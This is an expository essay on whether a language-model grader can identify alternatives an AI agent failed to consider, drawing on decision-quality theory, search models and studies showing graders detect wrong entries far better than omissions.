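# Whether a model grader can judge alternatives an agent failed to consider

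## The creative-alternatives criterion and the grader's task

A model grader is a language model that scores another AI system's work against written criteria. Developers use model graders to test AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Agents sometimes make decisions, such as which supplier to use or whether to postpone a launch, and grading those decisions requires a standard for good ones. Decision analysis, a discipline that grew out of engineering and operations research, offers such a standard. One of its requirements is that the decision maker had good alternatives to choose from. This requirement is unusual to grade because the grader has to identify options that the agent did not consider and that appear nowhere in the text being graded.

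### Decision quality

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, coined the term "decision analysis" in the 1960s for methods of making hard choices under uncertainty. In 1981 he and three colleagues founded a consulting firm, Strategic Decisions Group. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute to Howard, Myron Tribus, a client of the firm, helped establish the approach now known as decision quality.

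The approach is to judge a decision as of the time someone makes it, regardless of the outcome. In *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) describe a driver who has had too many drinks and gets home without an accident. The driver was lucky, but the decision to drive was still bad. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point with poker, where the right play is the one with the best odds, even if those odds are only 51% and the play will often lose the hand.

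*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods paper on language models' decisions, argues against judging AI agents by outcomes, even though outcomes are easy to record. An outcome depends partly on events the agent does not control, and a decision that made good sense given the agent's information can score badly against an answer key that reflects different information. The paper also reports that its authors could not credibly produce a key of correct choices for each decision under realistic conditions. The remaining option is to judge the process, which includes what the agent knew, what it wanted, and what it chose between.

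*Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) sets six requirements for a good decision process: a frame that fits the problem (a statement of what the decision is about and what falls outside it), creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and a commitment to act. The second requirement corresponds to the creative-alternatives criterion in a grader's instructions, which is that the agent should choose from a set of good, distinct and feasible options.

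Analysts hold that a decision is only as good as the weakest of its six requirements. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has the decision maker rate each requirement from 0 to 100%, where 100% means that more work on it would not be worthwhile. Under the weakest-link rule, a decision rated 40% for alternatives and 90% for the other five requirements is a 40% decision, even though its average rating is about 82%.

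This is a rule of thumb from consulting practice, not a measured law. It makes sense for alternatives in particular because even flawless reasoning over a list can only find the best option on that list. One could object that a short list does no harm when it happens to include the best option, but this approach doesn't give credit for luck.

### What analysts ask of an alternative

An alternative is a course of action that the decision maker could take. Analysts test whether it is under the decision maker's control, doable, significantly different from the other alternatives in ways that matter, and potentially attractive, meaning that it might be valuable enough to interest someone. Spetzler and colleagues combine the first two tests under the word "feasible".

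The test of difference applies to the whole list, while the other tests apply to one option at a time. Air freight with one carrier and air freight with another are both feasible and perhaps both attractive, but they count as one alternative. Spetzler and colleagues also ask that the list cover the range of possible choices, contain no decoys (options put there to make a favourite look good), and stay short enough to analyse. In their view, four alternatives are probably better than three, but twenty are not better than four.

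Versions of the checklist differ in emphasis. Bickel (2020) labels the requirement "Creative, Doable Alternatives" in the lecture slides *Decision Quality*, while the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas asks for "realistic and feasible" alternatives and leaves creativity out. A grader works from the wording it is given, so one told to look for creativity could mark an agent down for a list of practical but unimaginative alternatives that a grader without that instruction would pass.

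Spetzler and colleagues tell a story that shows what a missing alternative can cost. An oil company had spent thirty years on a technique for extracting bitumen from deep oil sands with steam. Its project team wanted to build an extraction site and a refinery together on a remote piece of leased land, and management kept turning the plan down. Eventually the company's decision board insisted on a full set of alternatives, including more modest ones, and the team grudgingly supplied them. The analysis then favoured extracting the bitumen with the new technique and paying others to refine it. However carefully management had weighed the team's original proposal, that choice was not in it. (This is a consultancy's account of its own success, so it illustrates the idea and does not prove it.)

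People seem to routinely miss good alternatives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) examined important personal decisions in which the full set of desirable alternatives was not obvious, and found that decision makers identified less than half of their desirable alternatives. AI agents may do better, but a grader should not start by assuming that an agent's list is complete.

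### Graders and rubrics

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. Code can do this, for instance by running tests on a program the agent wrote, and so can a person or a language model. From here on, "grader" means a language model. It typically reads either the transcript, which records everything that happened in the run, including tool calls and reasoning, or only the agent's final answer.

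It also reads a rubric, a written list of criteria with a rule for scoring them. Rubrics vary widely. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise problems in professional work unprompted, has 15 criteria per task, and its grader marks each one pass or fail without seeing the others. *MoReBench* (2025), on moral reasoning, weights its criteria from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for something essential to the answer. With other rubrics, the grader gives a single score, say from 1 to 5.

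You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the common arrangement as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ is whatever context the grader gets with it (the rubric, perhaps a model answer), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Anything else that the verdict needs has to come from what the model $J$ already knows. For many criteria that is no hardship. For the creative-alternatives criterion it is most of the job.

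### The four steps, on an example

Suppose an agent is managing a product launch, and a component will arrive late. Six responses are worth weighing: delay the launch, send the component by air freight, buy it from a second supplier, do a partial launch (in fewer places, for example), redesign the product to use a substitute part, or renegotiate the delivery date with the main customer. The agent compares the first three, picks air freight and explains why.

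To score the agent on its alternatives, a grader has to get four things right.

1. It lists the options that were available to the agent when it decided.
2. It matches that list to the options that the agent weighed.
3. It judges which of the unmatched options deserved the agent's attention.
4. It turns the result into a score.

Three sets keep the bookkeeping straight. The worthwhile set, $S^*$, holds all the options that were available to the agent and worth weighing at the time. The agent's set, $A$, holds the options that it did weigh. The grader's set, $G$, holds the options that the grader believes were worthwhile, once it has listed what it can think of and struck out the bad ones. $G$ is therefore the grader's attempt at $S^*$, which it never sees. Here is one way the example might go:

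| Option | Worthwhile ($S^*$) | Weighed by the agent ($A$) | On the grader's list ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | yes | yes | yes |
| Air freight | yes | yes | yes |
| Second supplier | yes | yes | yes |
| Partial launch | yes | no | yes |
| Substitute part | yes | no | no |
| Renegotiated date with the main customer | yes | no | no |

Coverage is the share of the worthwhile set that the agent considered:

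$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap S^*|}{|S^*|} = \frac{3}{6}.$$

The agent omitted the other three options. The grader in the table can identify one of them, the partial launch, but cannot fault the agent for omitting the other two.

The second step requires judgment. An agent that writes "pay for expedited shipping" has probably weighed air freight, and an agent that mentions a second supplier only to say that there is no time to look for one has arguably weighed that too. A grader that reads only the final answer may also miss options that the agent considered and dropped in its reasoning, and so work with a smaller $A$ than the true one. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) faced a similar matching problem in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, where they measured what share of an expert's grading criteria a model had also produced. For each expert criterion, software picked out the six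 most similar candidates, and a language model decided whether any of them expressed the same requirement. No human independently checked those decisions, so the coverage figures depend on a language model's judgment of whether two criteria are the same.

At the third step, the grader applies the analysts' tests. For example, it might strike "buy the supplier outright" from its list because a launch manager has no power to do that.

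None of this measures how well the agent chose. Air freight may be the best of the six options, in which case the agent chose correctly after considering only half of them. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) splits product recommendation into 19 possible points of failure. It recommends evaluating coverage of suitable candidates separately from selection among them, because a failure at either can keep a suitable product out of the final advice. The analysts place selection mainly under sound reasoning.

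The four steps describe what the grading has to get right, but that doesn't mean a grader should have four prompts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up model graders on essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric cut the grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders, and breaking the criteria into smaller parts did consistently worse than simpler methods. None of the tasks involved missing options, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test a four-stage pipeline before trusting it.

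### Criteria that need only the text

By comparison, Karkehabadi and colleagues quote a criterion from a set of legal tasks that requires the executive summary of a due diligence memo to include the total contract value of $43.2 million. The grader only has to check whether the figure is in the summary. *KWBench* describes grading as "a binary question applied to text", which fits this case exactly.

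The grader can easily catch a memo that omits the figure, because whoever wrote the legal rubric had already worked out what the memo should contain and put it in the criterion. Missing alternatives are harder to catch because the criterion "The agent considered a good set of alternatives" doesn't name any, so the grader has to supply them. Anthropic draws a similar distinction for research agents. Checking that sources support each claim requires only the claims and the sources, but checking coverage requires someone to first define the key facts that a good answer must include.

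Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how graders perform without the material that a verdict depends on. In one case, a system read three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages did not settle the question. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in all three runs. When the same grader also saw the passages, it flagged the error because one passage gave a price range. On a larger collection of claims with human labels, three graders that saw only the output reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source text, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. Every grader with the source text was more accurate than any grader without it, even though the models differed at least tenfold in price.

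Judging missed alternatives is in one way harder than judging missed information, because there may be no passage to give the grader. The case file might mention that the main customer is flexible about dates, but nobody has written down "renegotiate" as an option. It is easier in another way, because a model that knows something about logistics can think of air freight unaided, whereas nobody can guess the contents of an unseen passage about building costs. Kumar and colleagues call a grader's own knowledge a second channel, partial and unreliable, and for alternatives it is often the only one.

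### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, no known published study tests whether a grader, given an agent's decision, can identify the options the agent failed to consider. Several studies come close. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 test cases built around single decisions by research agents, but every case supplies the candidate answers, so the test cannot show whether anyone would notice a missing one. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), human experts graded models' answers to 413 executive decision tasks, but none of the five attributes in their common rubric concerns alternatives. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a model grades the reasoning behind agents' decisions, and its scores correlate at 0.92 with those of human experts, but it is given the relevant facts and the correct verdict. *Can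 LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) tests whether models can produce good alternatives, which is the agent's task rather than the grader's.

Two other tasks are closer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) deals with clinical notes that an AI system writes from a recorded consultation. Some of its graders check only that the consultation supports everything in the note, while others also check for important omissions. A careful reader could find the missing facts in the transcript. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) has models list every acceptable answer and, in a separate task, judge whether a single candidate belongs in the set. In one version, the set is every word on a given list that satisfies a rule, so a computer can generate the full set and show exactly what is missing. No such rule generates the responses to a late component. The six responses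 in the example are complete only by stipulation, and a real grader would first have to decide what belongs in $S^*$.

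## Which unconsidered options should count against the agent

Nobody could weigh every conceivable response to a late component, so a grader that finds an option missing from the agent's list still has to decide whether leaving it out was a fault. An option belongs in the worthwhile set $S^*$ if it was available when the agent decided, distinct from the other options in the set, and promising enough to justify the effort of weighing it. Analysts apply similar tests to any alternative, but these also account for when the agent decided and how much effort it takes to consider one more option.

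### Availability

An option was available if the agent had permission and time to take it, and either knew of it or could have found it.

To judge whether an option was within the agent's control, a grader needs to know who was going to make the decision as well as which tools the agent had. Suppose the agent could email suppliers, but only the sales director was allowed to promise the main customer a new date. Treating renegotiation as outside the agent's control makes more sense if the agent had to act alone overnight. But the agent could have asked the sales director, and if its job was to advise a manager, then the manager was the decision maker and anything in the manager's power was available.

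It is usually simpler to judge whether an option would have taken too long. If engineers need six weeks to redesign the product around a substitute part, and the original part arrives in four, the redesign can't make this launch any earlier.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three. An agent might not know about a suitable substitute part because it never opened the folder containing the specification, even though one search would have turned it up. If graders counted only the options an agent knew about, it could raise its score by looking at less. It seems better to count whatever the agent could have found with reasonable effort, and to include that effort in the work of weighing the option. Spare stock that a supplier announces the day after the decision still doesn't count, because no search would have found it in time.

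Graders often read the record after the outcome is known, so they can easily misjudge whether an option was available to the agent. If a storm grounds the cargo flight, the second supplier looks like the obvious choice and a backup plan looks like something any competent agent would have considered. People who learn how something turned out tend to overstate how likely it looked beforehand. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a report of similar shifts in language models that compared clinical timelines. Jhang's own design separates a forecast a model makes before learning the outcome from one it reconstructs afterwards, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

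The obvious precaution is to cut the transcript at the moment of decision and give the grader only the first part. Telling the grader to ignore the rest is weaker, because the rest is still in its input. Even with the transcript cut, a grader with web access or more recent training data than the agent may have information about a freight service that did not exist when the agent decided.

### Distinctness

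Coverage is a fraction, so it depends on how finely the grader divides the options. In the example, the agent considered three of the six responses, so its coverage is 50%. The grader could instead sort the six into three groups: living with the late part (delaying, launching partially or renegotiating the date), getting a part sooner (air freight or a second supplier), and doing without the part (the redesign). The agent considered something from two of these groups, so its coverage would be 67%.

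Dividing the options more finely can lower the agent's coverage even though its work is the same. A partial launch could mean fewer regions, existing customers only, or a smaller allocation for everyone. If those are three options, the worthwhile set grows to eight and coverage falls to 38%. The agent could also sensibly combine options, for example by flying in enough components for the main customer and delaying everyone else. The original six options make fifteen pairs, so a grader that counted each pair separately would have 21 options and put coverage at 14%.

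The analysts' phrase, "significantly different in ways that matter", suggests how finely to divide options. Two options are distinct if something the agent was unsure about could make one of them good and the other bad. Two air carriers count as one option if the concern is customs clearance, because customs would hold up both, but as two if the concern is that one carrier has no space this week. A domestic and an overseas second supplier might be one option in most years and two during a port strike. This test won't settle every case, but it makes the count depend on the decision rather than on how finely the grader happens to divide options.

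*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* shows how much a definition of an alternative can exclude. The researchers took moral dilemmas with two options and added to each a compromise, which keeps something important from both sides, and a "reframed" alternative, which changes the terms of the conflict. They trained the people who wrote alternatives not to present a mild variation of the compromise as a reframing. One of their bad examples merely added a procedural condition to an original option. The prompt for models also ruled out reframings that mixed, sequenced or reweighted the original options.

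Under those definitions, a partial launch is a compromise between launching and delaying, not a reframing. Renegotiating the customer's date is closer to a reframing because it changes the deadline that caused the problem. A grader whose rubric used the stricter definition would excuse an agent for omitting the partial launch. That seems wrong for this decision, because a mixture of two options can be the best one available.

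The grader should use the same level of detail to count the options the agent considered and the ones it omitted. It would be unfair to split the omitted options finely while treating everything the agent said about suppliers as a single option. Choosing the level of detail before reading the agent's answer would also help, because it leaves less room to adjust the count to fit an impression of the agent.

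### Worth

Some options are available and distinct but still not worth anyone's time. To decide which, compare what the agent could expect to gain from one more option with what it would cost to find and weigh it. Let $M$ be the value of the best option so far and $X$ the value of the next one, which the agent doesn't know yet. If $X$ turns out to be lower than $M$, the agent keeps the option it had and has lost only the cost of looking. If $X$ is higher, it gains the difference. So one more option deserves a search if

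$$E[\max(X - M,\, 0)] > c,$$

where $E$ means the expected value and $c$ is the cost, in the same units as the values.

Take a simple case where the values of options are independent of each other and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of $n$ such options is worth $100n/(n+1)$ on average. The expected gain from adding one more is the difference between that figure for $n+1$ options and for $n$:

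$$\frac{100(n+1)}{n+2} - \frac{100n}{n+1} = \frac{100}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

| Options weighed so far | Average value of the best one | Expected gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.9 |

The gains shrink quickly, so the number of options worth weighing depends heavily on the deduction for weighing each one. With a deduction of 2 points, six options are worth weighing, and an agent that stopped at three has covered half of them. With a deduction of 3 points, five are worth weighing, and the same agent has covered 60%. With a deduction of 6 points, the agent was right to stop at three, and its coverage is complete.

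These figures average over what the agent might find. An agent that has already weighed some options has an idea of how good they are. If the best so far is worth $M$, the expected gain from considering another is $(100-M)^2/200$, which is 8 points when $M$ is 60 but only half a point when $M$ is 90. If considering another option takes 2 points off the agent's total, the agent should keep looking until it has one worth at least 80.

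A short list can therefore be good enough, provided the agent had good reason to think that air freight was worth 90 when it stopped looking. Without that reason, it should have kept looking even if air freight turned out to be worth 90, because a decision maker gets no credit for luck.

A 100% rating for alternatives on the scale from Strategic Decisions Group rests on the same comparison, so it never required an exhaustive list, only that the next option was not worth looking for. (The formula doesn't give the lower ratings, though. Nothing in it makes three options out of six a 50% on the consultants' scale.)

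### When options differ in promise

So far every unseen option has had the same prospects, so a grader can tell how many options the agent should have looked at but not which ones. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the more general problem, in which options differ. A searcher called Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with its own opening fee, opening time and odds for the reward inside. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

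Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the value in hand that would leave Pandora indifferent between opening that box and stopping. Ignoring delays, the reservation price $z_i$ of box $i$ solves

$$c_i = E[\max(X_i - z_i,\, 0)].$$

This is the rule for worth with the two sides set equal, and the threshold of 80 above is an example. Pandora should next open the box with the highest reservation price. She should stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can calculate it without planning the whole search.

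Long shots can therefore be worth trying early. Weitzman gives the example of a firm choosing between two technologies. Alpha costs less to develop, takes half as long, has a much higher expected reward and carries less risk. Omega has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The best plan is to start with omega, by a small margin (an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9), though most people would presumably start with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the firm can skip alpha if omega pays off and can still develop it if omega fails.

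The same reasoning applies to the substitute part. Suppose the redesign has a 20% chance of working and being worth 90, is otherwise worth nothing, and takes 2 points to investigate. Its reservation price is $90 - 2/0.2 = 80$, so the agent should investigate it if the best option so far is worth less than 80, even though its average value is only 18. If the agent already has an option worth 70, there is no point in considering a partial launch that everyone agrees is worth between 55 and 65, because it can't beat that option. A grader that ranked omissions by average value would wrongly fault the agent for leaving out the partial launch and excuse it for leaving out the redesign.

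Weitzman lists many of the model's limits. It does not allow for correlated values, new opportunities that turn up during the search, or a binding deadline, and a late component involves at least the deadline. Pandora also sees all the boxes from the start, whereas an agent often omits an option because it never thought of it. The version with identical boxes fits that situation better, if trying to think of another option counts as opening the next box.

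The formula's most damaging assumption is probably that the options' values are independent. Suppose the values of different responses to the late component range over $1 million, and an AI agent can weigh another one for $10 of computing. By the formula, it should weigh 315 options. Spetzler and colleagues doubt that twenty alternatives are better than four. By the fiftieth idea, an agent is likely to be producing variants of the first ten, and a near-copy of an option already weighed has almost no chance of beating it by much. If the agent thinks of its most promising options first, the later ones are also worse on average. Weighing an option also usually takes more than computing, since someone may have to request a quote, wait for a reply and read the comparison.

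So a grader can't calculate $S^*$, but it can consider the factors in the rule: how much was at stake, how good the agent's best option already looked, how likely the missing option was to beat it, and how much effort it would have taken to find out.

### Whether a model can judge which options are promising

A grader that applies the test of worth has to estimate how good an omitted option might have been. There is some evidence, from the same study of moral alternatives, that models' judgments of options depend on who wrote them. The study's dataset, MoralAltDataset, contains 307 dilemmas. People wrote the two added alternatives for 164 of them, GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered out bad ones. Fifteen models and a group of human participants then picked one of the four options in each dilemma.

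| Who chose | Picked an added alternative written by people | Picked an added alternative written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The gap appears in all fifteen models, ranging from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nearly 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B. GPT-5 had a gap of 45 points, not much above the average of 41, so the gap isn't mainly due to GPT-5 recognising its own work.

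The two sets of alternatives belong to different dilemmas. The dilemmas that GPT-5 handled may have been better suited to a third option, or its alternatives may have been more specific or better (evaluators in the study generally preferred model-written alternatives). *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* therefore presents the gap as descriptive, not causal. The human figures are some evidence against these explanations, because if the GPT-5 alternatives were much better overall, people should have picked them more often too. But people and models could respond differently to the same difference in quality.

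An older experiment avoids the confound. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, showed models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which to choose. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's descriptions 87 to 88% of the time, depending on the prompt. Human research assistants preferred them only 28% of the time. The result for summaries of scientific papers was inconclusive, because people also leaned towards GPT-4's text. These models are long out of date, the human sample was small, and describing a product is not the same as proposing an option. Still, the product result makes it more plausible that at least part of the gap in the moral dilemmas comes from the writing.

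If a grader favors options that sound like a model wrote them, it might count a weak but polished option as a serious omission and dismiss a blunt suggestion worth considering, such as a logistics manager's "just ring the customer". Rewording all the options in one style before grading might reduce the problem, though a model doing the rewording could reintroduce its own preferences.

The grader's instructions can matter too. The main prompt in the moral study had models consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When the researchers tried a neutral prompt on twelve of the models, all twelve picked the added alternatives less often, by 1 to 13 points. A rubric that favors creative solutions could similarly change which options a grader treats as worth considering.

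### How courts treat neglected alternatives

US courts have faced a similar problem under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement for certain projects and to cover feasible alternatives in it. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), opponents of a nuclear plant complained that regulators had neglected "energy conservation". The Supreme Court sided with the regulators. It held that a statement does not fail for omitting every conceivable alternative, "regardless of how uncommon or unknown", and that judges must go by the information available at the time. Critics also had to describe an alternative in enough detail to make reasonable people look further. "Energy conservation" fell short partly because it could cover an almost limitless range of actions, which is another example of the problem of grain.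 A scoring rule could similarly require graders to name the option the agent omitted.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado, et al* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the majority told judges to defer to agencies on which alternatives are feasible, within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even a deficient environmental impact statement need not invalidate a project's approval unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have changed the decision. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that courts should still step in when an agency has missed something major. Graders have less reason to defer. Judges defer partly because an agency knows its field better than they do, but a grader may know as much as the agent, and its job is to find the agent's weaknesses. Judges also have a project's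 opponents to point out missing alternatives, while a grader working alone has to think of them itself.

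## Why graders catch bad entries more often than missing ones

A grader can show that the agent in the launch example missed a good option by naming just one, such as the partial launch. Anyone can then check whether that option was feasible and worth considering. But the grader could show that the agent missed nothing only by ruling out every other response to a late component, and nobody has a list of those.

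Bad entries are easier for a grader to catch than missing ones because they are on the list. If an agent weighed three options, a grader looking for a bad one has three things to judge. If all three pass, the grader has shown that none of the listed options is bad.

### What a perfect reviewer could establish

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives a formal argument for this asymmetry in Observation 2, which concerns answer keys but applies to any list under review. Let $V$ be the set of all candidates, $S^*$ the set of candidates that belong on the list, as before, and $A$ the list itself.

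The argument assumes that the reviewer, who may be a person or a model, learns for certain whether any candidate $x$ it names is in $S^*$. But the reviewer cannot ask about every candidate outside $A$, and it has no coverage certificate, which is outside information about how many members $S^*$ has or what kinds of member it must include.

A reviewer can find the bad entries by asking $|A|$ questions, one for each entry on the list. Finding the missing ones is harder. Suppose there are 20 conceivable responses to the late component, and the agent weighed three. The reviewer can ask about only 16 of the other 17, and learns that none of them belongs in $S^*$. The last one still might, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent's list is complete.

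The uncertainty grows quickly when the reviewer asks fewer questions. A reviewer who asks about ten of the 17 candidates and hears "no" each time still doesn't know whether any of the other seven belong in $S^*$. That leaves $2^7 = 128$ possible versions of $S^*$, not necessarily equally likely, and the agent's list is complete in only one of them. The uncertainty is worse in real decisions, because nobody can count the conceivable responses.

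A coverage certificate would help. If the reviewer learned that $S^*$ has six members, and all three of the agent's options were good, the reviewer would know that three were missing, but not which three. Whoever issued the certificate would also need to know a good deal about $S^*$ already, which is what the review was supposed to find out.

The argument shows that a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing, but an omission can still be easy to notice. The reviewer's first question might have been about the partial launch. The argument also depends on treating every unexamined candidate as an open possibility, but an experienced logistics manager who has been through the obvious responses has good reason to think that most of the rest are poor. The manager can reasonably judge the list probably complete without being certain. And since the argument applies to both people and models,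 it can't be used to predict how often either will find an omission.

A grader's two possible verdicts deserve different treatment. When the grader names an alternative the agent missed, other people can check that claim, but when it reports nothing missing, they learn only that this grader didn't think of anything.

### Planted errors in answer keys

To measure how often models notice omissions, the same researchers planted errors in 240 answer keys. Each key listed the English words that can have a particular meaning, according to WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. The researchers made three versions of each key: a correct one, one with two wrong words added, and one with two valid words removed. A model then read a key and proposed words to remove and words to add. It got credit for finding an omission only if it named one of the removed words.

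| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Additions proposed per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The smaller models often proposed additional words, about one for every key that needed none, but rarely the right ones. The largest model recovered far more of the missing words but also made five times as many spurious additions. Some of those additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

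The Qwen models are old and fairly weak. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, caught 86% of the wrong words and recovered 57% of the missing ones. These raw rates are much more balanced than the Qwen models' rates, but GPT-5.1 also edited most of the keys that were already correct. The researchers therefore subtracted from each raw rate the rate at which it made the same kind of edit to a correct key. In a second version of the test, the model saw a list of 15 words and a spelling rule, such as "contains a double letter", and reviewed a key that was supposed to list the words satisfying the rule. It could find every missing word by going down the list of 15.

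| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to correct keys | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Wrong words added | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Word meanings | Valid words removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |
| Spelling rule | Wrong words added | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Spelling rule | Valid words removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |

The 9.2-point difference for missing words under the spelling rule has a 95% interval from −1.3 to +19.7, so it could be zero.

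The subtraction is harsh, though. To score a catch, GPT-5.1 had to name a word that was really missing, but any addition at all to a correct key counted as a false alarm. A model that added words at random would score far below −27, so the negative figure doesn't mean that its suggestions were worthless. If somebody checks each suggested word, recovering 57% of the missing ones is useful. If the model reports only that something is missing, it is close to useless, because it would say so about 84% of the complete keys. That is a good reason to make graders name the omission. (The subtraction is just as harsh on wrong words, and they still come out well ahead in both tasks.)

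The model had little help with the review that produced these results. The researchers did not tell it how many words each key should have or give it a checklist of the kinds of word to look for, and they say that help like this could narrow the gap.

The imbalance can also build up over several rounds of review. If each round only removes entries, the list can become more accurate but not more complete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes a system for writing school test questions in which a model repeatedly reviewed the draft answer keys. Wrong entries became rarer from one round to the next, while omissions became more common. An automated evaluator traced 316 failures to omissions in the key and only 33 to wrong entries. But when the researchers reran the evaluator on the same questions, it repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts, so the ratio is at best evidence that omissions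 were the more common problem. An agent that revises its options in response to such reviews might likewise drop its weak options without adding the ones it missed.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Answer keys are short lists of words, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested graders on longer writing, the notes that AI systems draft from medical consultations. Models extracted the facts that each transcript established, and the researchers used those facts to repair a reference note until it was complete. They then made flawed copies of the note, each with a single error. The main test paired 495 flawed notes with their clean versions. Of the flawed notes, 293 were missing a fact, and the other 202 had a false claim added or a true one altered.

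The researchers built eight graders by combining three choices: whether to check the note only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to use one call to the model or combine the results of eight. Their main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a grader scores the flawed note below its clean version. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

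On added or altered facts, the eight graders scored from 0.79 to 0.94. On omissions, they scored from 0.50 to 0.63. The four that used a single call show the pattern:

| What the grader checked, and how it answered | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
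| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, score | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The last two columns matter most in practice, because a grader normally sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. They give the detection rate (the share of flawed cases that the grader flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of complete cases that it wrongly flags). The best of the eight on paired discrimination combined eight scores for accuracy and completeness. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference within the noise.

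The same grader did better when the fact was gone entirely (0.69) than when the note restated it somewhere else (0.53). Something similar could happen with options. An agent might mention in its summary that the main customer is relaxed about the delivery date but never weigh a new one. A grader could easily take the mention as a sign that the agent had considered a new one.

The omissions in this test are artificial, and no outside clinicians labelled them, so the exact figures may not hold for omissions in real notes. The result for wrong statements has better support, because the researchers' best grader scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors.

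### Why better prompts did not fix it

Telling the grader to look harder for omissions can also make it raise more false alarms. In the table, adding completeness to the yes/no grader's instructions raised its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

We can think of the grader as assigning each note a level of suspicion and flagging every note above some threshold. Separation is how much more suspicion the flawed notes receive than the clean ones. If the two groups are thoroughly mixed, lowering the threshold flags more of both, and raising it flags fewer. Asking about completeness mostly lowered the threshold, while asking for a score instead of a yes or no mostly raised it.

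The MEDEC texts show this clearly because their errors are all wrong statements, not omissions. The researchers tested two prompts on them that differed only in that one also asked about completeness. That request raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of correct texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The chance that the grader rated a random flawed text worse than a random correct one was about 0.80 with one prompt and 0.81 with the other, so the request made the grader flag more texts of both kinds without making it noticeably better at telling them apart.

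Automated prompt optimisation did no better. The researchers used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on training examples, has a model read a record of what went wrong, and keeps rewrites that score higher. Starting from their best grader, GEPA produced a prompt that passed the acceptance test they had set. On 47 consultations not used in the search, the new prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the roughly 0.06 by which a single run of the original could vary. It caught 11 of 131 omissions, compared with 17 for the original, at the same false-alarm rate.

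Detection did improve when the researchers changed the prompt of a grader already in commercial use, replacing a line that excluded omissions from the errors with an instruction to report them. The detection rate was 25.6% with the new instruction, compared with 13.1% when the line was simply deleted, and the false-alarm rate was 12.1% in both cases. Even so, the grader's paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.556 with the new instruction.

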